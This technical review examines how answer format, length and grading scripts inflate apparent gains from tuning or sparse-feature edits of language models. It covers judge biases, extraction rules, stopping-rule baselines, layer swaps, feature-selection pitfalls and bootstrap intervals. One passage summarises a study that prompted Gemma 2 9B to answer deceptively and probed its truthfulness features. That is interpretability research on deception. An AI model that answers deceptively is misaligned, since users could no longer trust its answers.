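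Layout can affect scores more than length does. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, with bias scores of 0.40 to 0.76. Two people who rated 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. Such judges would therefore favor a tuned model that has learned to write headings and lists, even after scores are corrected for length.

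Answer length can also influence human votes. Boughorbel and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a version that had received further preference tuning. On LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, the extra tuning raised the model's rating by 10 points in mathematics and 19 in coding. After the site adjusted for style, the mathematics gain became a loss of 12 points and the coding gain shrank to 6.

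### Extracting the answer

A script can remove much of the effect of an answer's form by finding the answer in the output and grading only that, but the score then depends on the script's rule for finding it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered each of 1,319 school-level maths problems once and three scripts scored the same saved outputs. A script that took the last number in each output gave an accuracy of 90.37%. One that required a number after a particular marker gave 87.87%, and one that looked for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%.

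The subtraction prompt shows how easily such rules fail. If the output is "45 - 4 = 41" followed by a repeat of the prompt, a rule that takes the first number returns 45. A rule that takes the last number may return the 4 from the repeated prompt, depending on where the output ends. A rule that takes the number after the first equals sign returns 41, but it returns nothing when the edited model outputs only "41".

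Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, turns this problem into a way to measure how much of a gain comes from form. The method scores the same saved outputs twice, once with a script $h$ from a public code repository and once with a fixed script $\omega$ that accepts any clearly stated answer, whether or not it is in a box. Each script gives a gain for the trained model over its base model:

$$g_h = \text{acc}(\text{trained}, h) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, h), \qquad g_\omega = \text{acc}(\text{trained}, \omega) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, \omega)$$

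$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_h - g_\omega}{g_h}$$

Reinforcement learning appeared to raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 science questions by 30.6 points when the grading script read only boxed answers. After the script was fixed, the gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain, came from the trained model putting its answers in boxes.

Lyu repeated this on three multiple-choice tests with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public scripts and 4.0 with the fixed script, so format accounted for 82% of the pooled gain. This share was 77% when language models replaced the fixed script for reading the answers. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt only reduced the share from 86% to 79%.

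The fixed script counts an output with no readable answer as wrong. If it skipped such outputs, a model could raise its accuracy by failing to answer hard questions. The script could read 87% of outputs from the base models and 88% from the trained ones, so its failures didn't favour either group.

The 82% figure doesn't hold for every model or test. For a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. On two maths tests, both the base and trained models boxed nearly all their readable answers, so scripts that read only boxes measured about the same gain as the fixed script. All of these models were also trained with reinforcement learning rather than ordinary instruction tuning. The method would suit Uyar's experiment well because it needs only the saved outputs, but the base model's rambling could still cause problems. Lyu had to leave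 out one small base model because nearly all its outputs ran to the token limit and the fixed script couldn't read enough of them.

### Truncating, forcing and matching

Truncation at the first answer removes rambling before grading. The experimenter cuts every output at the first point where it gives a complete answer, such as the first line break, and applies the same rule to all versions. If this raises the base model's score to the edited model's, the edit's gain came from stopping after the answer. For the subtraction prompt, the truncated output still has "45 - 4 =" before the answer, so the experimenter also has to extract the answer. Truncation also discards later corrections, so a model that writes 39 and then corrects it to 41 would lose credit for an ability it has.

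Forced stopping changes generation itself by inserting an end marker, or a phrase that asks for the final answer, at a chosen point. This is harmless if the model has already written its answer, but it can cause errors if the model is still working. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) sorts the failures that occur when researchers make reasoning models answer early. In 59% of them, the model produced only one or two characters, apparently an automatic response to the request. In another 30%, it gave an intermediate result, such as a partial sum. The remaining answers had the right size but the wrong sign, or were off by one. Forcing did much less damage later in the reasoning, with the gap below 5 points by about 70% of the way through.

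Forced stopping therefore suits Uyar's short prompts better than it suits the reasoning models discussed earlier. A low score after an early stop could mean either that the model can't solve the problem or that it needed another 200 tokens.

In a length-matched comparison, the experimenter compares answers of similar length without changing how the models generate them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval that gives the judge a reference answer of about the same length as the answer under test. This works if someone can write or select references at several lengths, but matching is harder with two versions of one model. Comparing them only on prompts where both write about 12 tokens would discard almost all the base model's outputs in Uyar's study. The few that remained might come from unusually easy prompts, and a result on those wouldn't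 apply to the rest. Dubois and colleagues found a similar weakness in a score that averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers. When one group is small, its average is unstable, and their truncation trick raised this score by 40.8 points.

### A stopping rule as the baseline

The most useful control may be a base model that has learned only when to stop. If it scores as well as the sparse edit, learning when to stop could explain the edit's score without any new ability from its features.

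The hand-written rules of Hewitt and colleagues, one of which makes ending more likely with each token, offer a model for this. The new probability of a next token $w$ after text $x$ is

$$p_{\text{new}}(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities sum to one.

In the subtraction example, suppose that after "41" the base model gives a 10% probability to ending the answer and 90% to a line break. A rule that multiplies the weight of ending by 81 changes the weights to 8.1 for ending and 0.9 for a line break, so the model now stops 90% of the time. After the first digit, the base model might give ending a probability of only 0.1%. The same rule raises that to about 7.5%, so the model usually still writes the 1. The rule contains no information about subtraction and works only because the base model is already more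 likely to stop after "41" than after "4".

A rule that gets stronger as the answer gets longer suits paragraph-length answers better than single-number answers. For short prompts, the experimenter could use a constant boost, or stop the output when the model starts to repeat the prompt, and choose the setting on separate prompts, as Hewitt and colleagues did.

Uyar reports no baseline that only applies a stopping rule. The paper's simple baselines (an average difference vector, random features and highly active features) all change the model's internal state, and their outputs still average about 47 tokens. These results show that an arbitrary small edit doesn't help, but not whether the full surrogate does more than make the model stop.

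A stopping rule might be too weak a baseline, because a tuned model also learns how an answer begins. Hewitt and colleagues tested a stronger one, which they call response tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses without the instructions, so the model could learn what answers look like but not which answer belongs to which request. It won 43.3% of length-corrected comparisons with the ordinary instruction-tuned version. A model trained on chess games instead won 2.1%, about the same as the base model, so further training on arbitrary text isn't enough.

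If a sparse edit beat a response-tuned base model on questions with checkable answers, that would be much stronger evidence that the edit had transferred ability. It would be a hard test for the edit, though, because response tuning changes all the model's weights and the edit adds only a few directions.

### The convergence gap between base and tuned models

Length can distort internal measurements as well as scores. If researchers average some property over every token that each model writes, a rambling base model contributes many repeated tokens that the tuned model never produces. The average then reflects differences in the text as well as differences between the models. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) removes this problem by running both models on the same tokens.

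The study asks how early in its stack of layers a model settles on its next token. At each layer, Zhou converts the residual stream into a provisional distribution over the next token, $p_l$, and compares it with the distribution after the last layer, $p_L$:

$$\text{convergence gap at layer } l = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, p_L)$$

If a late layer gives two tokens 50% each and the final prediction gives them 90% and 10%, the gap is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The gap would be zero if the layer's prediction already matched the final one.

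Zhou compared the base and tuned versions of six models: DeepSeek-V2-Lite, OLMo 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. In all six, the tuned version's intermediate predictions stayed further from its final prediction until later layers. A more confident final prediction could produce this result by itself, so Zhou also matched tokens on the confidence and spread of the final predictions. The gap in the late layers was still larger in the tuned models, by 0.425 or 0.762 depending on how Zhou decoded the layers. The tuned models also changed their most probable token more often in the late layers.

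To remove the effect of output length, Zhou had the tuned model write one continuation for each prompt, then fed the same tokens to both versions in four of the model pairs. The tuned model's late gap exceeded the base model's by 1.181 with the chat template and by 0.549 without it. So the difference doesn't depend on one model writing more, but about half of it depends on the prompt format. A neutral frame like Uyar's may similarly reduce the difference.

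The reverse replay, which used text the base model wrote, is less convincing. The excess fell to 0.610 with the template and was 0.025 after matching the final predictions (interval −0.183 to 0.233). The matching was poorer in this test, and Zhou uses it only as weak support. It remains possible that tuned models settle later mainly on text like their own.

Zhou then swapped groups of MLPs between the two versions while keeping the text fixed. Each group covered roughly 40% of the layers. The figures are average changes in the late gap across five pairs, excluding DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose MLPs have a different design.

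| Exchange | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tuned MLPs into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Putting the tuned model's late MLPs into the base model made it settle later, and the reverse swap made the tuned model settle earlier. Random changes of matched size in the late layers moved the gap by only 0.003, so disturbing layers near the output doesn't by itself explain the effect. A later run, which also varied the position and width of the late group, gave less clear results. With the full late group, the change from putting tuned MLPs into the base model fell to 0.070, with an interval that included zero. Swapping layers just before the late group also had a sizeable effect in the tuned model. The late layers matter most among those tested, but the study doesn't establish a sharp boundary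 between them and earlier layers.

### Late layers, judges and right answers in Gemma

The convergence gap doesn't measure answer quality, so Zhou added a case study in which the models wrote freely, up to 512 tokens. Like Uyar's experiment, it uses the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B. It compares the tuned model with a copy that has the base model's MLPs in the last 14 of its 34 layers (layers 20 to 33).

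| Measure | Tuned model | With the base model's late MLPs | Number of cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferred by judges, assistant-style prompts | 94.7% | 5.3% | 225 |
| Preferred by judges, safety and format prompts | 93.3% | 6.7% | 75 |
| Format compliance | 0.574 | 0.412 | 68 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 0.517 | 0.483 | 60 |
| Reasoning, exact match | 0.850 | 0.925 | 40 |

The judges almost always preferred the intact model, while scores on the two tests with right answers moved only slightly, one up and one down. Someone who saw only the judges' verdicts would conclude that the exchange had ruined the model. MMLU is particularly useful here because the model chooses among fixed options, so a long or badly finished answer shouldn't affect the score.

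However, the tests of content are small. The MMLU score fell by two questions (from 31 right to 29), and the reasoning score rose by three (from 34 to 37). Samples of this size could miss a real loss of several points, but they do rule out a collapse as large as the one in the judges' verdicts.

The judges' preference may reflect tone, layout, length or usefulness. Zhou gives no answer lengths for this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 94.7% a correction for length would remove. Format compliance fell from 39 of 68 cases to 28, which suggests that at least part of the difference was in form. Exchanging late layers also lowered the separate score for assistant-like style from 4.733 in the intact model to 3.929, while exchanging early layers left it almost unchanged at 4.751.

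These results fit Uyar's finding that an edit at one late layer has nearly the same effect as the two-layer surrogate. In this pair of models, the late layers seem to have a large effect on the form of an answer and a smaller one on its content. But Zhou removes the late changes from a tuned model whose earlier layers are still tuned, while Uyar adds a predicted change to an untuned base model. When Zhou put tuned late MLPs into base models and had them generate text, the results across the model families were noisier, so the case study doesn't show that late changes alone are enough to make a base model answer like a tuned one.

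## Keeping capability features and removing verbosity features

If the surrogate had separate features for right answers and for length, an experimenter could keep the first set and drop the second. Uyar tested this on Gemma 3 4B with two masks. The capability mask keeps five features and discards the rest of the surrogate. The verbosity mask removes a few features from the full surrogate.

### Scoring features and selecting the masks

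Uyar sorted features by relating each one's activity on a set of selection prompts to measured outcomes, rather than by what the features seem to mean. A feature's capability score combines standardised coefficients for factual questions, mathematics and formatting. Each coefficient estimates how many standard deviations an outcome rises when the feature's activity rises by one standard deviation. The verbosity score comes from predicting brevity excess, which is how far a response exceeds the requested length.

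Forward selection then builds each mask. It starts with an empty set, tries every candidate feature, adds the one that improves an objective most, and repeats until the mask reaches a fixed maximum size. Uyar describes the two objectives only in words. For a set $S$ of kept features and a set $R$ of removed ones, they correspond to

$$J_{\text{cap}}(S) = \text{capability}(S) - \lambda\,\text{carryover}(S)$$

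$$J_{\text{verb}}(R) = \left[\text{verbosity}(\text{full}) - \text{verbosity}(\text{full} \setminus R)\right] - \mu\left[\text{capability}(\text{full}) - \text{capability}(\text{full} \setminus R)\right]$$

The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the penalties, and the paper gives no values for them. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. A feature that raises capability by 0.03 and carryover by 0.1 improves the first objective by 0.02. A second feature that raises capability by 0.05 and carryover by 0.6 worsens it by 0.01, so the selector ranks the first feature higher even though it raises capability less.

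That penalty is a problem for this pair of models because the tuned model is the brief one. Exact match requires the model to stop after a right answer, but a feature that makes the base model stop there raises carryover and is penalized. The objective therefore partly works against the score it is supposed to raise. How much this affected the choice depends on the penalty's weight, which is unreported.

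Uyar froze both masks before running the test prompts. For comparison, Uyar also tested a random set of features and a set of highly active ones, each the same size as the capability mask.

### Results for the frozen masks

| Version | KL divergence | Capability | Mean length in tokens | Brevity excess | Carryover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 1.256 | 0 | 47.38 | 46.00 | 0 |
| Capability mask, five features | 1.255 | 0 | 47.38 | 46.00 | 0.000 |
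| Random features | 1.254 | 0 | 47.25 | 46.00 | 0.002 |
| Highly active features | 1.255 | 0 | 47.46 | 46.00 | 0.001 |
| Full surrogate | 0.901 | 0.070 | 16.65 | 1.42 | 0.923 |
| Full surrogate minus verbosity mask | 0.903 | 0.070 | 17.84 | 3.26 | 0.886 |

With the capability mask, the model passes none of the 300 capability prompts. A strict grader could miss some improvement, but this is unlikely because the mask's five features hardly change the model's predictions. The mask lowers the KL divergence by 0.001, compared with 0.002 for the random features and 0.355 for the full surrogate. On the subtraction prompt, the masked version still writes "45 - 4 = 41" and continues like the base model. Nearby selection cut-offs produced the same five features.

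Subtracting the verbosity mask keeps capability at 0.070, lowers carryover from 0.923 to 0.886 and makes the answers longer. The last two changes agree, because lower carryover here means output closer to the base model's. Compared with the base model, the version without the masked features is shorter by 47.38 − 17.84 = 29.54 tokens and has 46.00 − 3.26 = 42.74 less brevity excess, so the reconstructed formula gives

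$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{29.54}{35.46} + \frac{42.74}{45.48}\right) = \frac{1}{2}(0.833 + 0.940) \approx 0.886$$

Both shares are lower than the full surrogate's 0.867 and 0.980.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for the opposite of "soft" in at most two words. With the full surrogate, the model writes "Hard" and stops. Without the masked features, it still writes "Hard" but doesn't stop, and continues with long, repetitive text in the style of an instruction.

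A few such failures could account for the whole change. If outputs were capped at 48 tokens, as the averages suggest, an output that starts rambling after a short answer would grow by about 46 tokens. Four of these among the 100 brevity prompts would raise the average excess by 1.84, exactly the reported rise. About 16 among all 600 prompts would explain the extra length. The removed features therefore seem to help the model stop on a small number of prompts, and "verbosity mask" is a misleading name for them.

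Uyar says only that the mask was chosen to reduce the surrogate's verbosity, so it is unclear whether the selector failed. If the selector was meant to lower carryover, it succeeded, but carryover was a misleading measure. If it was meant to lower brevity excess, its choice raised brevity excess on the test prompts.

### Removing hesitation from a reasoning model

Hu and colleagues separated capability from verbosity more cleanly with the sparse adapters they had trained to stand in for a reasoning model's MLP changes. They began with one competition problem. After about 1,100 tokens, the model with adapters had correctly found a sum of 70, but its most probable next token was "Wait".

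To find out why, they built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature and each input token contributes to a prediction. Features that directly promote words such as "wait" contributed most. Those features depended in part on others that fire only at fixed formatting tokens in the prompt. The proposed answer, 70, contributed almost nothing, and no feature appeared to check it. Graphs for other prompts looked similar. In these cases, the hesitation seems to be habitual rather than a response to a detected error, which is a reason to expect that removing it would do little harm.

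The researchers then applied two rules to all of the roughly 229,000 adapter features. The first selected 4,812 hesitation features, which have "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promote most. The second selected 811 template features, for which at least 80% of the strongest activations fall at one fixed position in the chat template. Together these 5,623 features make up about 2.4% of the total.

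They tested the two groups of features by deleting them from the adapters and by adding them alone to the hybrid (the tuned model with the base model's MLPs and no adapters).

| Version | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---:|
| Full adapters | 5.5 |
| Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and template features removed | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | near 0 |
| Hybrid plus template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid plus hesitation features | 1.5 |
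| Hybrid plus both | 8.2 |

The fall in "wait" was expected because the researchers had picked features that promote it. Removing both groups shortened the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500, which is more informative. As a control, the researchers removed or added random features. Even 50,000 of these had smaller effects than the selected 5,623, so the number of edited features alone can't explain the result.

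Adding both groups to the hybrid produced more hesitation than the full adapters did. Adding 5,000 more features that fire just before hesitation words brought the rate back to normal without changing the length. Hu and colleagues suggest that these features make the model vary its phrasing.

Accuracy stayed mostly the same after the removal. On AMC23, answers shrank from 7,200 tokens to 3,200 with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy was also unchanged on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond. On the harder AIME25, it fell from 26% to 20%, or about two of the test's 30 problems. Second thoughts may help more on hard problems, but a two-problem difference is weak evidence of that.

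This partly separates the gain in accuracy from the increase in length, which had appeared together when the adapters were added. More than half of the length was unnecessary on three of the four tests. The shortened responses are still nearly three times as long as the hybrid's, so the result doesn't show that long working is unnecessary in general.

The separation of capability from verbosity carried over only partly to the original tuned model. That model has no adapters to delete features from, so Hu and colleagues ran the selected features alongside it and subtracted their output. At full strength, this made the model incoherent. At half strength, it shortened the responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy than in the adapter version. The researchers suspect that the features received internal states unlike those they were trained on.

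### Features that predict an outcome without changing it

The two studies also chose their features differently. Uyar scored features by how their activity is associated with an outcome, while Hu and colleagues chose most of theirs by the tokens they promote. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain why scores like Uyar's can be a poor guide to editing.

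They compare two predictions of what an edit will do. Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that the edit makes to the activations. The intervention attribution is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ measures how quickly the output changes as each activation changes, and the average is over prompts. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

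The other prediction uses only observations. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the output against a feature's activation across prompts, multiplied by the average change the edit makes to that activation. Guo and colleagues call it the probe-implied change, $\rho(\Delta)$.

Observing a model on ordinary prompts generally can't determine the effect of an edit, because the edit can push activations in a direction that didn't occur with any of those prompts. The observed data are consistent with any slope in that direction, positive or negative. In the experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the observed prompts, although each group contained at most 11 prompts and so spanned very little.

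With gradients available, the gap between the predictions splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each.

| Term | Example | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ | Value of the term |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stein residual, $s$ | $H$ is −1 or 1, the output is $H^3$, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Omitted-variable term, $c$ | Two activations are always equal, the output equals the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
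| Edit-gradient covariance, $e$ | $H$ is 0 or 2, the output is $H^2/4$, and the edit sets $H$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual arises when the response is curved. For example, a curve can pass through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) with a slope of 3 at both points, while the straight line through them has a slope of 1. The covariance term arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive, as often happens when an experimenter deletes a feature that fires rarely.

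The omitted-variable term is the most relevant to masks. Suppose two features always fire together just after an answer, but only one of them raises the probability of the end marker. Both predict short outputs equally well, so a regression on either one gives it a high score. But if only the feature with no effect on the end marker is added to the base model, the model still keeps writing after the answer.

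Guo and colleagues compared features' regression coefficients with their attributions and steering effects in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that included capital cities, antonyms and two-digit subtraction. For features picked by a statistical importance test, the attribution was typically only 3% to 5% of the regression coefficient. For features picked for their large coefficients, the coefficient was typically about 130 to 400 times the effect of steering with the feature in small steps. The attribution matched the effect of these steps almost exactly.

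Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that the importance test ranked first raised this to 0.353, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first deletion changed the activations four times as much. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the gap but adds little evidence.

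When the researchers deleted single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%. The regression's figures look worse than chance because it used only the last token of the prompt. It predicted no change for a feature that never fires at that token, and the researchers counted that as a miss. Averaging a feature's activity over all positions largely removed this problem, but the regression still greatly overstated the effects.

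In their test most similar to a small mask, they used some prompts to choose up to ten features per task, then deleted those features on other prompts. The table shows the average size of the change in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations.

| Model | Features chosen by attribution | Features chosen by regression coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 0.467 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.511 | 0.006 |
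| Gemma 2 9B | 2.165 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.310 | 0.001 |

The sets chosen by coefficient had almost no effect, much like Uyar's capability mask. One likely reason is that their features rarely fired on the new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution also beat sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their lead over the importance test was less certain, because its interval included zero when the researchers resampled tasks.

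The same explanation is plausible for the capability mask, but nobody has tested it there. Uyar calls the quantity that forward selection maximises a "predicted objective", which suggests that the selector estimated a mask's effect from feature scores instead of having the edited model write answers. However, Guo and colleagues edited features of an unmodified model rather than adding difference features to a base model. Attribution also describes the effect of small edits, so it can be inaccurate for large ones. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest activation, attribution's estimates were off by more than half for most features. Attribution is also inaccurate in their third toy example, where setting $H$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.5 on average, as the regression predicts, and not by 1.

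Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split when they told the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a linear classifier, called a probe, to read truthfulness from the model's activations. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Deleting 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting sets of features important only to the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. The shared features had a smaller advantage, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked features on half the data and tested them on the rest.

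A feature can change a model's answers without improving them. Of 90 changed answers that Tiwari and colleagues examined, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not rise. Selecting features for capability would therefore require testing whether an edit favours the right answer, as well as whether it has an effect.

Choosing features by the tokens they promote can also fail. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature whose direction points to variants of the word "primary". It fires on that word in the input, but strengthening it doesn't make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeats "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". To catch such cases, they strengthen each feature once on a neutral prompt and check whether its tokens become more probable. Keeping only features that pass this check roughly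 doubled the number of intended words in the steered text. Hu and colleagues similarly confirmed their choice of features by deleting and adding them and observing what the model wrote.

### Why the masks and the hesitation features behaved differently

The capability mask's small size may explain the tiny change in KL divergence. The mask has five features, while the hesitation set has 5,623. Each feature fires on few tokens, so five of them may add nothing at most positions. But small sets can have clear effects, as the 16 features of Tiwari and colleagues did, and larger sets are not always better. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) varied the number of steering features from 100 to 1,500. Success usually rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. Growing the capability mask step by step towards the full surrogate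 would test whether size is the problem, since the full set is known to work.

**Some features work only together.** In Hu and colleagues' model, the template and hesitation features produced 0.2 and 1.5 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens when added separately, but 8.2 when added together. Exact-match grading could create the same dependence in the other study. Suppose one feature makes the model leave out "45 - 4 =" and another makes it stop after "41". Neither produces a pass alone, so a selector that adds one feature at a time and grades the answers would measure no gain from either.

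A concept can also be split across several features. Liu and colleagues found that these fragments can have similar steering effects but very different scores, so a short list may include one fragment and miss the others. Adding features with similar directions improved results in all 24 of their comparisons, but by at most 4.5 percentage points, so splitting alone would probably not make a useful mask ineffective. Uyar reports no tests of pairs or groups, so it is still conjecture that the surrogate's features depend on one another in either way.

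Redundancy could explain the verbosity mask's small effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may use a feature without needing it, because another pathway can do the same job. If many surrogate features help the model stop, removing a few would leave most answers short and let a handful run on. This too is a conjecture. They also warn of the opposite error, in which an edit changes the answer through a route that the unedited model never used. A successful edit therefore shows that the features can control the output, but not that the tuned model relies on them.

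Both masks consist of features from a late layer whose predictions of the activation difference have a negative $R^2$. Uyar suspects that the selector was relying on a brittle or overloaded part of the surrogate. A late position is not a handicap in itself, since Arad and colleagues found that the features with the strongest direct effect on output sit mostly in the last third of Gemma 2's layers. The surrogate for that layer alone still scores 0.067, so poor prediction doesn't make the layer useless. Its features may offset one another's errors, so that the full sum works but a subset of five does not, though no experiment has checked this. Hu and colleagues instead trained their adapters to match both the tuned model's internal states and its predictions, which may have made the features easier to edit separately.

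The explanation that stopping is part of the task is better supported, because part of it follows from the scoring rule. Under exact match, a mask can raise the maths score only if it also reduces the rambling, and the carryover penalty made the selector less likely to choose features that would stop it. But a reasoning model can reach the same final answer with fewer uses of "wait", so Hu and colleagues could remove hesitation without violating a condition for passing.

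The scoring rule can't explain the whole result, because the five features barely changed the KL divergence, which doesn't depend on exact match. To separate the remaining explanations, an experiment would need a mask chosen by its measured effect on the base model's answers, with no penalty for stopping, and a grader that records the answer and the ending separately.

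## Held-out tests and bootstrap intervals

Uyar's five-feature capability mask had a good predicted score on the selection prompts, but the base model with this mask passed none of the test prompts. Results often shrink like this when a researcher picks the best of many candidates. An edit therefore needs a test on prompts that weren't used to make or choose it. A score from a few hundred such prompts is still uncertain, and an interval around it shows roughly how uncertain.

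### Three separate sets of prompts

The experimenter needs one set of prompts to train the surrogate, another to choose features and settings, and a third to score the final version. A surrogate can fit quirks of its training prompts, so a feature may look useful there only because it helps reproduce answers from the training data. The final version needs its own prompts because the experimenter compares many candidates on the selection set, and the winner usually owes part of its score there to luck.

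Suppose a base model passes 10% of prompts, and an experimenter tries 50 masks that are all useless. Each mask changes which prompts pass, but every prompt still has a 10% chance of passing. On 100 selection prompts, a mask passes 10 on average, and about 7% of masks pass 15 or more by luck. If the masks behave independently, the chance that at least one of the 50 passes 15 or more is $1 - 0.927^{50}$, or about 98%. The best of the 50 passes about 17 on average. It seems to add 7 points, but on 100 new prompts it would pass about 10.

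Forward selection can compare far more candidates than this. To build a mask of five from 1,000 features, it tries 1,000 sets in the first round, 999 in the second and 4,990 in all, although many sets overlap and so behave similarly.

*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving updates to clinical models, notes that a validation score is unbiased for a single model fixed in advance. The score becomes biased when it is also used to choose which model to keep. This happens even with a clean test set if the experimenter runs several versions on it and reports the best. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting a leaderboard by score selects for favourable noise as well as ability, even on held-out tasks. Uyar avoided this by freezing both masks before the test and reporting the failed versions alongside the successful one.

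Similar prompts in the training and test sets can also inflate a score. *BRIDGE* calls this group leakage. Uyar's example "Compute 45 - 4. Give only the final number." looks like one of many arithmetic prompts with the same wording. If the training set contained "Compute 46 - 4" in that wording, the test would partly measure how well the surrogate had learned the template. Uyar doesn't say how the prompts were divided. Keeping all prompts from each template in the same set would rule this out.

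Other studies of sparse features also use separate data for selection and testing. Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of steering vectors for each model pair, compared them on separate questions, and ran only the best set on the benchmarks. This gives a fair score for the chosen set, but their average recovery of 76% for RL-trained pairs comes from the best of three training runs and may be higher than a typical run would achieve.

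### The threshold sweep

An unlucky setting in the selector could explain why the capability mask failed on the test prompts. Selection bias can't, because it makes useless edits look useful. To check the setting, Uyar repeated the selection with four cutoffs, which, judging by their labels, control which features are available to the selector. Three gave the same five features and the same predicted objective. The fourth, a stricter exclusion rule, gave a different mask with a worse predicted objective.

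The selector is therefore stable under small changes to its settings, and the failure probably doesn't come from one badly placed cutoff. But the three identical masks provide only one test result. All four selections also share the same trained surrogate, feature scores and selection prompts, so a flaw in any of these would affect all four. Uyar acknowledges that the sweep does not improve test performance, but argues that it makes the null result more credible.

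The sweep chart also shows roughly how wrong the predictions were. Its scale for the predicted objective runs from 0.080 to 0.095, while the mask's measured capability on the test prompts is 0. The two numbers are not quite in the same units because the objective subtracts a penalty for carryover, but the selector evidently predicted a gain that did not occur.

### The paired bootstrap

A different sample of 600 test prompts would have given somewhat different scores. The paired bootstrap estimates how different by resampling the prompts already in hand:

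1. Score both versions on the same $n$ prompts and record the difference on each one, $d_i = s_i^{\text{edited}} - s_i^{\text{base}}$.
2. Draw $n$ prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Uyar used 10,000 resamples.
5. Sort the averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

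For example, five prompts might have differences of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.4. A resample that draws prompts 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 averages 0.6, and one that draws prompts 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 averages 0.2.

Each draw takes both versions' scores on a prompt together, because the versions tend to find the same prompts hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to statistics for language model tests, gives the variance of the average difference as

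$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\text{Var}(s^{\text{edited}}) + \text{Var}(s^{\text{base}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s^{\text{edited}}, s^{\text{base}})}{n}$$

If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance compared with treating them as unrelated.

Uyar reports these intervals on the test prompts:

| Comparison | Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
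| Full surrogate minus base model | Capability | 0.070 | 0.043 to 0.098 |
| Full surrogate minus base model | Length in tokens | −30.737 | −32.426 to −29.025 |
| Average vector minus full surrogate | Capability | −0.070 | −0.099 to −0.044 |
| Capability mask minus base model | Capability | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Effect of removing the verbosity mask | Capability | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Effect of removing the verbosity mask | Length in tokens | 1.192 | 0.515 to 1.971 |
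| Effect of removing the verbosity mask | Carryover | −0.037 | −0.067 to −0.013 |

We can check the first row by hand. The full surrogate passes 21 of the 300 capability prompts and the base model none, so each difference is 0 or 1, and the normal approximation gives

$$0.070 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.070 \times 0.930}{300}} = 0.070 \pm 0.029$$

or about 0.041 to 0.099, close to the reported interval.

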